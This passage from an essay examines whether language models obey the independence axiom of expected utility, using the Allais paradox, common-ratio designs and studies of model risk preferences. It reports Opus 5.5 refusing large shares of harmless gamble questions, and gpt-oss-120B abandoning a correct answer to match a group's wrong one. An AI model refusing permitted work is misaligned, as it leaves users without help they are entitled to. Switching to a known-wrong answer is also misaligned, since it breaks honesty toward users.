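Subtracting the same expression for M gives the difference between the two mixtures, α(E[L] − E[M]). The third gamble N drops out and α is positive, so the mixture containing the gamble with the higher expected value also has the higher expected value. In Allais's problem, the riskier option's expected value is $390,000 higher in both pairs. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, it is $200 higher in the sure pair and $50 higher in the scaled-down pair. An expected-value maximiser therefore chooses the riskier option in both pairs of each problem.

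Allais's prizes are in the millions, however, and the newest models are more cautious at those stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the expected value.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
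| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

This caution is compatible with independence. At $10 million, the logarithmic chooser from the first section, who has $50,000, would accept 13% less than the expected value. The very cautious chooser, whose utility is minus one divided by wealth, would accept 25% less. If a utility function explains the models' caution, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 resemble the logarithmic chooser, who answers risky-risky in Allais's problem, and Sonnet 5 resembles the very cautious one, who answers safe-safe.

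The models' caution grew with the stakes, so at least part of it must come from how they value money. Distorted probabilities alone would produce the same percentage discount at every stake. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, a 50% chance has a weight of 42%. Someone who used that curve and valued money at face value would accept about 8% less than the expected value at $10 million, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and also at $10.

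### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Some models also changed their certainty equivalent depending on who would receive the tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Opus 5 departed furthest from expected value in realistic stories, where it was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a steady fund and a riskier one. Opus 5 calculated that the riskier fund had a higher average return but chose the steady one. One reason it gave was that the pension fund should maximise the probability of meeting its obligations.

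That rule satisfies independence, as does the chooser in the GPT-4 section who only wants to win something. But the same reply also included an objection to staking the teachers' retirement on a coin flip when a certain return was available. That kind of objection applies to the Allais pair with a sure option but not to the scaled-down pair, where both options are gambles, so a model that followed it could show the Allais pattern. Nobody has tested this, but it seems the most likely way for a current model to violate the axiom in the human direction.

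Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because it refused so many questions. It declined every choice about its own tokens and 69% of choices on behalf of a person. Refusing is not the same as choosing the safer option, though they describe it as extreme risk aversion. In a story about how much autonomy an AI should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. As they also note, this looks like a reaction to the wording. Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 calls.

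### What gambles with even odds cannot show

A certainty equivalent of 10 tokens does not prove that a model treats all probabilities correctly. Suppose a chooser values prizes at face value but weights probabilities with the curve

w(p) = p^0.6 / [p^0.6 + (1 − p)^0.6].

The formula treats p and 1 − p alike, so a 50% chance keeps a weight of exactly 50%. In every test with even odds, at any stakes, this chooser looks like an expected-value maximiser. The formula distorts other probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky's problem shows.

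| Choice | Value of safer option | Value of riskier option | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tokens, or 50% chance of 20 | 9 | 10 | Riskier |
| 11 tokens, or 50% chance of 20 | 11 | 10 | Safer |
| $3,000, or 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,000 | 2,787 | Safer |
| 25% chance of $3,000, or 20% chance of $4,000 | 1,023 | 1,213 | Riskier |

The last two answers form the Allais pattern, which the benchmark cannot detect because it never changes the probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that testing only even odds may miss distortions of this kind.

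The researchers could turn their test into a common-ratio test by adding a version with both chances divided by four. The model would then choose between a 25% chance of some number of tokens and a 12.5% chance of 20. An expected-utility maximiser would switch at the same number as before. The chooser in the table would switch at 13.9 instead of 10, which is still inside the benchmark's range.

The same limit applies to *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave four OpenAI models a game of 90 choices between a sure result and an even gamble. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the models gambled more overall and chose less randomly. Less randomness should make a false common-ratio effect rarer, but this game cannot detect a real one.

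### Ties, and when a tie-break is a certainty effect

Other models have shown preferences similar to GPT-5.6's for a sure 10 tokens. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, published in October 2026, reports choices that nine chat models made that June. Most of them usually chose the option with the higher expected value, and the option without risk when the expected values were equal.

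| Model | Took the gamble when expected values were equal |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 38.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.6% |

Each percentage covers about 570 trials of three kinds, all with gambles at even odds and amounts of up to £12:

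- an even chance of winning or losing the same sum, against a guaranteed £0
- an even chance of winning a sum or getting nothing, against half the sum for certain
- an even chance of losing a sum or losing nothing, against a certain loss of half the sum

A habit of answering "A" or "B" cannot explain the low figures, because the gamble appeared equally often under each letter. The figures pool three kinds of trial, however, so a model that takes the gamble 28% of the time might do so about equally often in all three, or it might nearly always gamble on losses and seldom otherwise. In a version about buying shares, where every tied gamble could win or lose the same percentage, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 declined all 184 when they faced the choices one at a time without a history.

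Whether this preference is a certainty effect depends on what the model does when neither option is certain. Raising the sure prize in Kahneman and Tversky's problem to $3,200 gives the two options in each pair the same expected value. The sure pair is then $3,200 for certain against an 80% chance of $4,000. The scaled-down pair is a 25% chance of $3,200 against a 20% chance of $4,000, each with an expected value of $800. Several tie-breaking rules lead to the sure $3,200 but to different choices in the scaled-down pair.

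| Rule for ties | Sure pair | Scaled-down pair | Certainty effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a certain payment if there is one, otherwise the larger prize | Safe | Risky | Yes |
| Take a certain payment if there is one, otherwise toss a coin | Safe | Either | Yes |
| Take the option whose payoff varies less | Safe | Safe | No |
| Take the better chance of winning something | Safe | Safe | No |

The rule about variation satisfies independence. The variance of a gamble is E[x²] − E[x]², where x is the payoff, so if two gambles have the same expected value, the one with the smaller variance also has the smaller E[x²]. Because E[x²] is a probability-weighted average, mixing both gambles with a third cannot reverse their order. The rule violates only the continuity axiom, because any gain in expected value outweighs any amount of risk. In practice, nobody could tell such a chooser from an expected-utility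 maximiser with a very slight dislike of risk.

Every tied trial in the June data had a certain option, even if only a certain £0, so the data cannot distinguish between these rules. In the LessWrong experiment on choices and prices, models tended to choose the gamble with the better chance of a smaller prize although neither gamble was certain, which hints at a general preference for safety.

In one part of its experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* replaces the sure prize with a 95% chance of it. The same change could serve as a direct check. In the tied problem, the choice would be between a 95% chance of $3,200 and a 76% chance of $4,000, each with an expected value of $3,040. If a model no longer preferred the safer option, its earlier preference was due to certainty itself.

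Even a tie-break that favours certainty would have little effect on the famous problems, because it applies only when the expected values are equal or nearly so, and in Allais's own gambles they are far apart. An experimenter would see the violation only by setting the sure prize at almost exactly the gamble's expected value.

### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people and found that the models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5, and their answers depended heavily on the order of the options and on whether the prompt described gains or losses. For the human participants the correlation was only 0.14,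 probably because Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

Results from open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the two groups. The standard version of Qwen2.5 7B belonged to the conversational group, and the version with mathematical training belonged to the reasoning group.

Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles, each with gains and with losses.

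| Safer option | Riskier option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 34% chance of 96 | 33% chance of 100 | 32.64 and 33 |
| 3,500 for certain | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 and 4,000 |
| 20% chance of 4 | 10% chance of 7 | 0.80 and 0.70 |

The pair with prizes of 96 and 100 is the scaled-down half of Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problem, with prizes divided by 25. The other half, a choice between a certain 96 and a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, is missing. None of the three pairs is a scaled-down version of another, so no combination of answers can violate independence.

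Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices. For GPT-5.1 they estimated a power of 0.87 for prizes and a γ of 0.81 for the weighting curve, a mild version of the human distortion. For the reasoning model Olmo 3 32B Think, the estimates were 1.33 and 1.16, a distortion in the opposite direction. With either set of estimates, prospect theory predicts the expected-value choice in all three pairs, so these distortions do not imply a violation of independence there.

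The GPT-5.1 and Olmo estimates disagree about Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem. Under the GPT-5.1 estimates, an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 5% less than a sure $3,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 9% more than a 25% chance of $3,000, which is the Allais pattern. The Olmo estimates favour the riskier option both times. Three pairs of gambles are too few to settle which prediction is right, and Ge and colleagues advise caution about the fitted numbers. The simpler reading is that both models maximise expected value and would choose the riskier option both times.

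The models' choices also moved away from expected value when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated odds. The shift was large for conversational models and modest for leading reasoning models. This format would change Allais's problem, because a list of 20 draws from option 1B has an 82% chance of containing no zero, in which case the model would see a gamble that had never paid less than a million.

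### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested Allais's gambles, or a common-ratio pair, on a model released in 2026. The closest studies measure something else. Tak and colleagues put independence questions to older open models, but a chooser with the Allais pattern would pass one of those questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* covers six axioms and includes leading models, but does not test independence. It reports that the models consistently avoided gambles that were worse in every respect, so careless errors would be a poor explanation if such models did violate independence.

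On the available evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol should answer risky-risky. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are harder to predict and would be more informative to test. Sonnet 5 is cautious at high stakes, which puts it close to the point where an expected-utility chooser switches from risky-risky to safe-safe. Near that point, even a slight extra weight on certainty could produce the Allais pattern.

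## Recalled answers or stable preferences

If GPT-5.6 Sol answered risky-risky on Allais's four gambles, as its other choices suggest it would, its answers would satisfy independence but would not show how it arrived at them. The gambles appear in textbooks, encyclopedias and lecture notes, usually beside an explanation of which answers are consistent, so a model trained on a large share of the internet has probably processed the solution many times.

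### Four explanations and what they predict

The model may recall the answer, reproducing what its training text gave as the consistent choice. It may calculate the expected values and choose the lottery with the larger one. It may treat a question about two lotteries as a test of rationality and give the answer it associates with a rational agent, although nobody asked it to. Or it may have a stable utility function that produces both these answers and its choices elsewhere.

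| Change to the test | Recall | Calculation | Compliance | Stable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs | Old answer persists, even where it is now worse | Switches where the expected values cross | Follows the standard the prompt suggests | Switches at the same point in both pairs |
| Disguised story | Consistency falls | No change | Consistency falls if it no longer looks like a test | No change |
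| Prizes other than money | Consistency falls | Multiplies quantities, whatever they are worth | Depends on the wording | Matches the model's other choices about those goods |
| No written reasoning | No change | Many more errors | Little change | More noise, same switching point |
| Gambles near indifference | Old answer persists | A tie-breaking rule decides | The wording decides | Answers split about evenly in both pairs |

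These entries follow from what each process needs. Recalling an answer takes a recognisable problem but no arithmetic, so disguising the problem should disrupt it and switching off written reasoning should not. Calculation needs stated numbers and room to work, so it should survive a disguise but suffer without written reasoning. Compliance needs a cue. A utility function needs none of these, although its answers can still be noisy. When two options are exactly equal in utility, its answers are random, so only the direction of any violations is informative in that case.

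When the prizes are sums of money, a model that calculates expected value is hard to distinguish from one with a stable utility function. If utility is proportional to money, both always choose the option with the higher expected value. Their choices can differ only when utility is not proportional to money.

### A disguised common-ratio pair

Suppose a remote clinic needs antivenom and must choose between a courier who will certainly bring 55 vials and one who has a 70% chance of bringing 90 and otherwise brings none. In a separate conversation, the clinic chooses between a 20% chance of 55 vials and a 14% chance of 90. This is a common-ratio problem with both chances divided by five, but it uses no money and none of Kahneman and Tversky's numbers. If the utility of no vials is zero, an expected-utility maximiser chooses the 70% chance of 90 vials when 0.70u(90) > u(55). The condition for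 choosing the 14% chance of 90 is 0.14u(90) > 0.20u(55), which is the same inequality multiplied by 0.20.

One consistent pair of answers here would still prove little, so the experimenter also varies the number of vials in the smaller delivery. The table gives the answers for 40, 55 and 66 vials. The prospect-theory chooser uses the parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

| Chooser | 40 vials | 55 vials | 66 vials |
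|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected vials | Risky-risky | Risky-risky | Safe-safe |
| Expected utility, with the square root of the number of vials | Risky-risky | Safe-safe | Safe-safe |
| Prospect theory | Risky-risky | Safe-risky | Safe-risky |
| Repeats "risky both times" | Risky-risky | Risky-risky | Risky-risky |
| Repeats the famous human pattern | Safe-risky | Safe-risky | Safe-risky |

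The most informative answers are at the ends of the table. When the smaller delivery is 66 vials, the larger one is riskier and averages only 63 vials, so a model that takes the larger one in both choices is either fond of risk or repeating itself. When the smaller delivery is 40 vials, a model that follows the human pattern gives up 23 vials on average for certainty, then accepts the lower chance when neither delivery is certain. Not even the prospect-theory chooser does this. A model with a stable preference switches its answer as the smaller delivery grows, and if that preference fits expected utility, it switches at the same number of vials in both choices.

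The experimenter would also run the original $3,000 problem. A model that answers it consistently but chooses safe-risky in the antivenom problem has probably learned the solution to the famous problem rather than the principle behind it.

Adding a sentence that says the clinic has 50 patients who need one vial each can separate calculation from utility. In that case, 90 vials help no more patients than 55 do, so anyone who cares about the patients takes the 55 in both choices. A model that multiplies vials by probabilities takes the 90 in both, since 63 is more than 55. Both patterns satisfy independence, but only the first takes into account what the vials are for.

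### Famous problems and altered ones

Researchers have made comparisons of this kind mostly with puzzles that have a correct answer. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) altered well-known problems without changing their logic. One was the Linda problem, in which people judge an outspoken former activist more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The researchers gave models a worked example of this problem before a new question of the same type. Every model they tested did worse when the example called Linda "Bob". GPT-4 and Claude also did worse on a puzzle about racing 25 horses when the horses were changed to bunnies.

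Their statistical test would suit Allais problems. A model would answer 100 problems, each in a famous and a disguised version, where b is the number it answers consistently only in the famous version and c is the number it answers consistently only in the disguised version. If recognition has no effect, b and c should be about equal, and z = (b − c)/√(b + c) will rarely exceed 2. With b = 25 and c = 9, z is 2.7.

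Models have improved since then, but a milder version of the problem persisted into 2026. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models on probability questions, each with and without written reasoning. Accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones, where GPT-5.4 Thinking did best at 84%. Models solved the classic paradoxes almost perfectly, apart from Simpson's, but did more than 20% worse on average when the researchers disguised them. The stronger models sometimes recognised the source anyway, so the drop may be larger on problems they don't recognise at all.

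The most revealing question was a reversed Monty Hall problem. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which the player wants. The player picks a door, and the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep. It turns out to be the ordinary one. If the player picked the golden sheep (probability 1/3), the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the player picked the car (also 1/3), the host would have revealed the ordinary one only half the time. The golden sheep is therefore behind the chosen door with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the player should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is the correct answer to the original problem.

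Changing the $5 million prize in Allais's gambles to $1.05 million sets a similar trap. 1B is then worth $995,000 on average, against a sure $1 million for 1A, and 2B is worth $105,000, against $110,000 for 2A. Every risk-neutral or risk-averse expected-utility chooser answers safe-safe, and the prospect-theory chooser does too, by a small margin. A model that answered risky-risky, or gave the human pattern, would be answering the original problem.

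For choices under risk, the closest existing evidence comes from the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* reports that 26 of 28 models made finite bids for the standard game, with a median of $10, about what a cautious person might offer. When the researchers stopped the game after 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21, 26 of the 28 models bid that value. But nobody who would pay at most $10 for the original should pay $21 for the short version, which never pays more and pays less if all 20 tosses are tails. The figures imply that at least eleven models did roughly that. The models seem to bid low on the famous version out of learned habit and to calculate their bids for the altered one. The habit may not come from memory of this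 particular puzzle, though, because a model that can't act on an infinite expected value still has to produce some number.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed payoffs so that the remembered result was no longer profitable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people tend to reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, a player who rejected got 40 points, so the profitable rule was to reject any offer below 40. Twelve open models received the same offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points.

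Only one of them, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, put its threshold in the right place. Qwen3 32B had no threshold in the ordinary game, but here it rejected offers of up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, both less than the guaranteed 40. This cut-off is close to the human one and is hard to explain except as recall. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points in place of a guaranteed 40. None of the four explanations covers a model that doesn't respond to the payoffs, and an Allais test would count such a model as consistent if it always chose the same option. Bin Tareaf chose models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't describe the leading systems.

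### Asking a model to name the experiment

Bin Tareaf checked for recall more directly by asking the models, outside the game itself, to identify each experiment from its instructions. Whether a model could name the experiment did not predict how it behaved. *EconCausal* (2025) reports a similar result for 19 models that predicted the findings of economics papers. When asked for the title, an author and the journal, closed models got all three right for 23% of papers and open models for 0.6%. A given model was not reliably better at predicting the findings of papers it could name than those of other papers.

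These null results are weaker evidence than they look because, as *EconCausal* points out, a model can reproduce a finding without being able to name its source. Also, every model tested can probably name the Allais paradox, in which case a recognition question can't distinguish one model from another.

A better approach is to look for human effects whose cause doesn't apply to models. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes tests of whether models judge rule violations differently under time pressure, which changes people's judgments by giving them less time to think. Mentioning a deadline doesn't shorten a model's computation, but Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash still shifted as people do. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B did not shift, and GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 responded in ways unlike people. The shifts also changed with the system prompt and the endpoints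 of the rating scale. Some models do seem to copy human results, but the effect is sensitive to the test setup and varies even between models of the same period.

### Knowing the human pattern and showing it

A model trained on text about the Allais paradox can reproduce both the choices people usually make and the choices the axiom requires. Its answer may depend on which of these the prompt seems to call for. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, separated the two kinds of answer by running classic psychology experiments with and without naming them, and with either textbook or invented content.

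The framing experiment is the closest to a choice between gambles. When the prompt did not name the experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B almost always took the sure option, whether outcomes were described as gains or as losses. When the prompt named it, the model took the sure option 99% of the time for gains and 38% of the time for losses, which is the human pattern. The gap between gains and losses was wider with invented content (79 points) than with the original content (62 points), so the model had learned the general pattern of the effect and was not reciting the textbook's figures. The same model never went along with a group's wrong answer in an unlabelled version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some of those replies it gave the correct answer first and then switched to the group's.

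Compliance might lead a model that otherwise calculates to give safe-risky answers when the prompt mentions a study of the Allais paradox. It might also lead a model that otherwise gives safe-risky answers to calculate when the prompt mentions a rational agent, though Bini and colleagues' rational-investor sentence had only a small effect. Bose has not tried giving a false label, which would show whether the model follows the name or recognises the task. All but one of the experiments used a single model.

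Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that describing a human bias to a language model can produce that bias in the model. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, where Tenits and Tanas are invented currencies of equal value. Both models then favoured Tenits, although people could have preferred the 12 Tenits simply because 12 is more than 11. The researchers also showed the models abstracts of three scientific reviews of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains. The reviews put the weight of a loss at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times that of a gain. The models' own loss aversion followed the figure in the abstract, although the text described loss aversion as a bias.

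In that experiment, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which is close to telling them to imitate it. The result is therefore better evidence that the models follow instructions than of anything they absorbed in training. It still matters for tests of the Allais paradox, because explaining the paradox in the prompt before asking the questions may itself lead models to make the paradoxical choices.

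Without such cues, models tend to err in the other direction. Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, 2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When GPT-4o was asked to choose as a participant itself, the correlation was 0.90. Its training data surely included many accounts of how people depart from expected value, but it didn't apply them to unlabelled gambles. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, it made less rational predictions, which were closer to people's actual choices.

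The best evidence against recall as a general explanation of consistent choices is the model's behaviour on nearly ten thousand obscure gambles. The model could not have memorised answers to all of them, and their expected values predict its choices almost perfectly. Recall could still explain its choices on the famous gambles.

A predictor that relies on rational choice has trouble with people who show the Allais pattern. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang had 267 people make 13 choices between gambles, write instructions for an AI agent, and then make 13 more choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the second set with 71% accuracy from the written instructions and 74% from the earlier choices, compared with 65% when it had no information about the person.

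Ellis and Huang then counted how many Allais-type effects, including reversed ones, each person had shown in the first set, from none to four. Each additional effect lowered the model's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when it worked from instructions and by 2.6 when it worked from choices. For people with no effects, accuracy was 77% with instructions and 78% with choices. For people with all four, the estimates imply about 61% and 68%.

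They think such people have more complicated preferences, which are hard to put into words. Someone who follows expected utility needs to describe only a utility function, while someone who follows prospect theory also has to convey how they weigh probabilities. Choice noise would also explain much of the result, because people who answer partly at random often show Allais-type effects and are hard to predict. But noise alone would not explain why instructions suffered more than choices. Ellis and Huang also fitted an expected-utility model to each person's first 13 choices. It predicted 75% of the later ones, about as well as Opus 4.5, and a prospect-theory model did no better. Thirteen choices are probably too few to estimate a probability-weighting curve, so that comparison doesn't settle which account is right.

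The study also tested cases where a person's choices and explicit instructions pointed to different answers. When given both, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If compliance with instructions explains some consistent Allais answers, it probably explains more of them in one model family than in another.

### Scenarios that no model had read

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tried to keep models from recalling answers by writing new scenarios. He gave five models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, three options instead of the two in the classic experiments. They could choose 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, all with an expected value of 0.5. The points stood for market share, career progress, a lead in a championship game or control of disputed territory, and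 each scenario had a gain version and a loss version.

| Scenario | Certain option chosen, gains | Certain option chosen, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |
| Numbers only, forced choice (GPT-4o and o3) | 100% | 100% |

In the first three scenarios the models behaved as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did, gambling more to avoid losses. The effect was absent or weak in the merger and trade stories and reversed in the career story. Payne argues that models which had simply memorised "people gamble when they are losing" would have gambled in every scenario. This is a persuasive argument that the models were not just recalling one famous finding. Payne thinks they instead absorbed human habits of judgment from the language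 people use about sport, war and careers.

But the stories differed in more than wording. In the championship story about losses, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who wants to win gains nothing by keeping the deficit from growing by half a point, and GPT-4o gave a reason close to this for choosing an all-out attack. Some of the apparent framing effect may therefore be a sensible response to what the points were for.

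Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the bare mathematics. The answer was indifference in all 200 of o3's replies and in 196 of GPT-4o's 200. In the replies Payne prints, o3 starts from a value function proportional to the points, from which indifference follows by arithmetic. When he required a choice, both models took the certain option every time, for gains and losses alike. Many 2026 models break ties the same way.

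Every option in these scenarios has the same expected value, and no scenario has a scaled-down counterpart, so the study doesn't test independence. It could easily do so by dividing the chances by four, which would give a 25% chance of half a point, a 12.5% chance of 1 point and a 6.25% chance of 2 points. A model that kept taking the least variable option would satisfy the axiom. If it moved to one of the larger prizes once nothing was certain, it would show the Allais pattern in a story it could not have read.

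The contrast between the stories and the numbers matters most for the question of stable preferences. According to Payne, o3 worked out the expected values in about 85% of its replies to the military scenarios and still gambled more when the story was about losses. The calculations were correct, but they only showed that the options had equal expected values, so the choice then depended on the story. A utility function over points could not produce this pattern, although one over victories, territory and careers might.

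### Switching off written reasoning

A model that calculates should do worse when it can't write out its working, and several studies have found this. When GPT-4o predicted people's choices in Liu and colleagues' experiment without reasoning first, the correlation with expected value fell from 0.94 to 0.28. The researchers also fitted 18 models of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's unreasoned answers. The best fit was a mixture in which some answers used the stated probabilities properly and others treated every outcome as equally likely. This differs from noise around a stable preference, because ignoring the probabilities makes an option with a 1% chance of a large prize look excellent. The small open models that Tak and colleagues tested also did worse when they answered directly.

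Reasoning doesn't seem to uncover one underlying preference, though. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, step-by-step explanations generally made the choices of small open models more deterministic, but they changed the estimated risk aversion in no consistent direction. The bias towards one position on the page also grew in size in all four models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen3 8B it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. If reasoning only revealed a stable utility function, the choices would become less noisy and risk aversion would stay the same, so reasoning partly creates the preferences these models express.

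Results for larger models give more support to stable preferences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested choices that don't come from textbooks. They offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions fitted expected utility given their own estimates.

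With p as the estimated chance of success, an expected-utility maximiser accepts when p·u(1) + (1 − p)·u(−1) > u(0), which means when p is above

[u(0) − u(−1)] / [u(1) − u(−1)].

For someone who values each dollar equally, this cut-off is 50%, and for a risk-averse chooser it is higher. Many of the large models declined contracts in a way that implied a cut-off above 50%. But a chooser who distorts probabilities also has a cut-off, though a different one, and so passes this test while violating independence elsewhere. Barkan and colleagues provide evidence that a model's choices can follow from its own beliefs and a fairly constant attitude to risk in a setting with no famous answer to recall.

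### When a learned rule counts as a preference

One could object that the four explanations matter less than they seem to, because economists usually identify preferences with patterns of choice, whatever produced them. A person who learned to compare expected values in a statistics course, and now does so with every bet, has a preference for higher expected value. Savage corrected his own Allais choices by applying a principle, and the corrected choices still count as his preferences. If a model applies a rule from its training just as consistently, its choices seem to count as preferences too.

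This objection is right about origins but depends on the word "consistently". Savage could apply his principle to any two gambles that share an outcome, including ones he had never seen. The rule "in the Allais problem, take 1A and 2A" applies only to that problem, so following it does not amount to having a preference about risk. Bin Tareaf uses a similar standard for bargaining, where he requires that a rejection threshold exist and change with the payoffs before he counts it as evidence of a preference.

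Qwen3 32B's threshold of 30 does not meet that standard. GPT-4o's choices meet it for gambles with stated odds, provided the model reasons first, because they follow expected value across thousands of unfamiliar cases. The most stable models of 2026 meet it more fully, since their switching points barely changed when researchers reworded the question. GPT-3 falls well short because its answers to the same odds changed with the description.

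The standard should not be stricter for models than for people. Many people would also answer the antivenom question differently from a money question with the same odds, and the prices people put on gambles often disagree with their choices between them. A fair comparison would therefore test how well each one's choices in familiar problems predict its choices in new ones, as Ellis and Huang did for people. The same design would work for a model, by fitting a utility function to 13 of its choices about money and measuring how well the function predicts 13 choices about vials, contracts or careers.

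The clinic with 50 patients would be the hardest of those cases for a model that calculates expected value. If the model chooses the 90 vials, its rule extends to an unfamiliar story and satisfies the independence axiom, but the rule only counts vials. If it chooses the 55 vials in both choices, and the 90 when there are 90 patients, its choices depend on what the prizes are worth, as a utility function requires.
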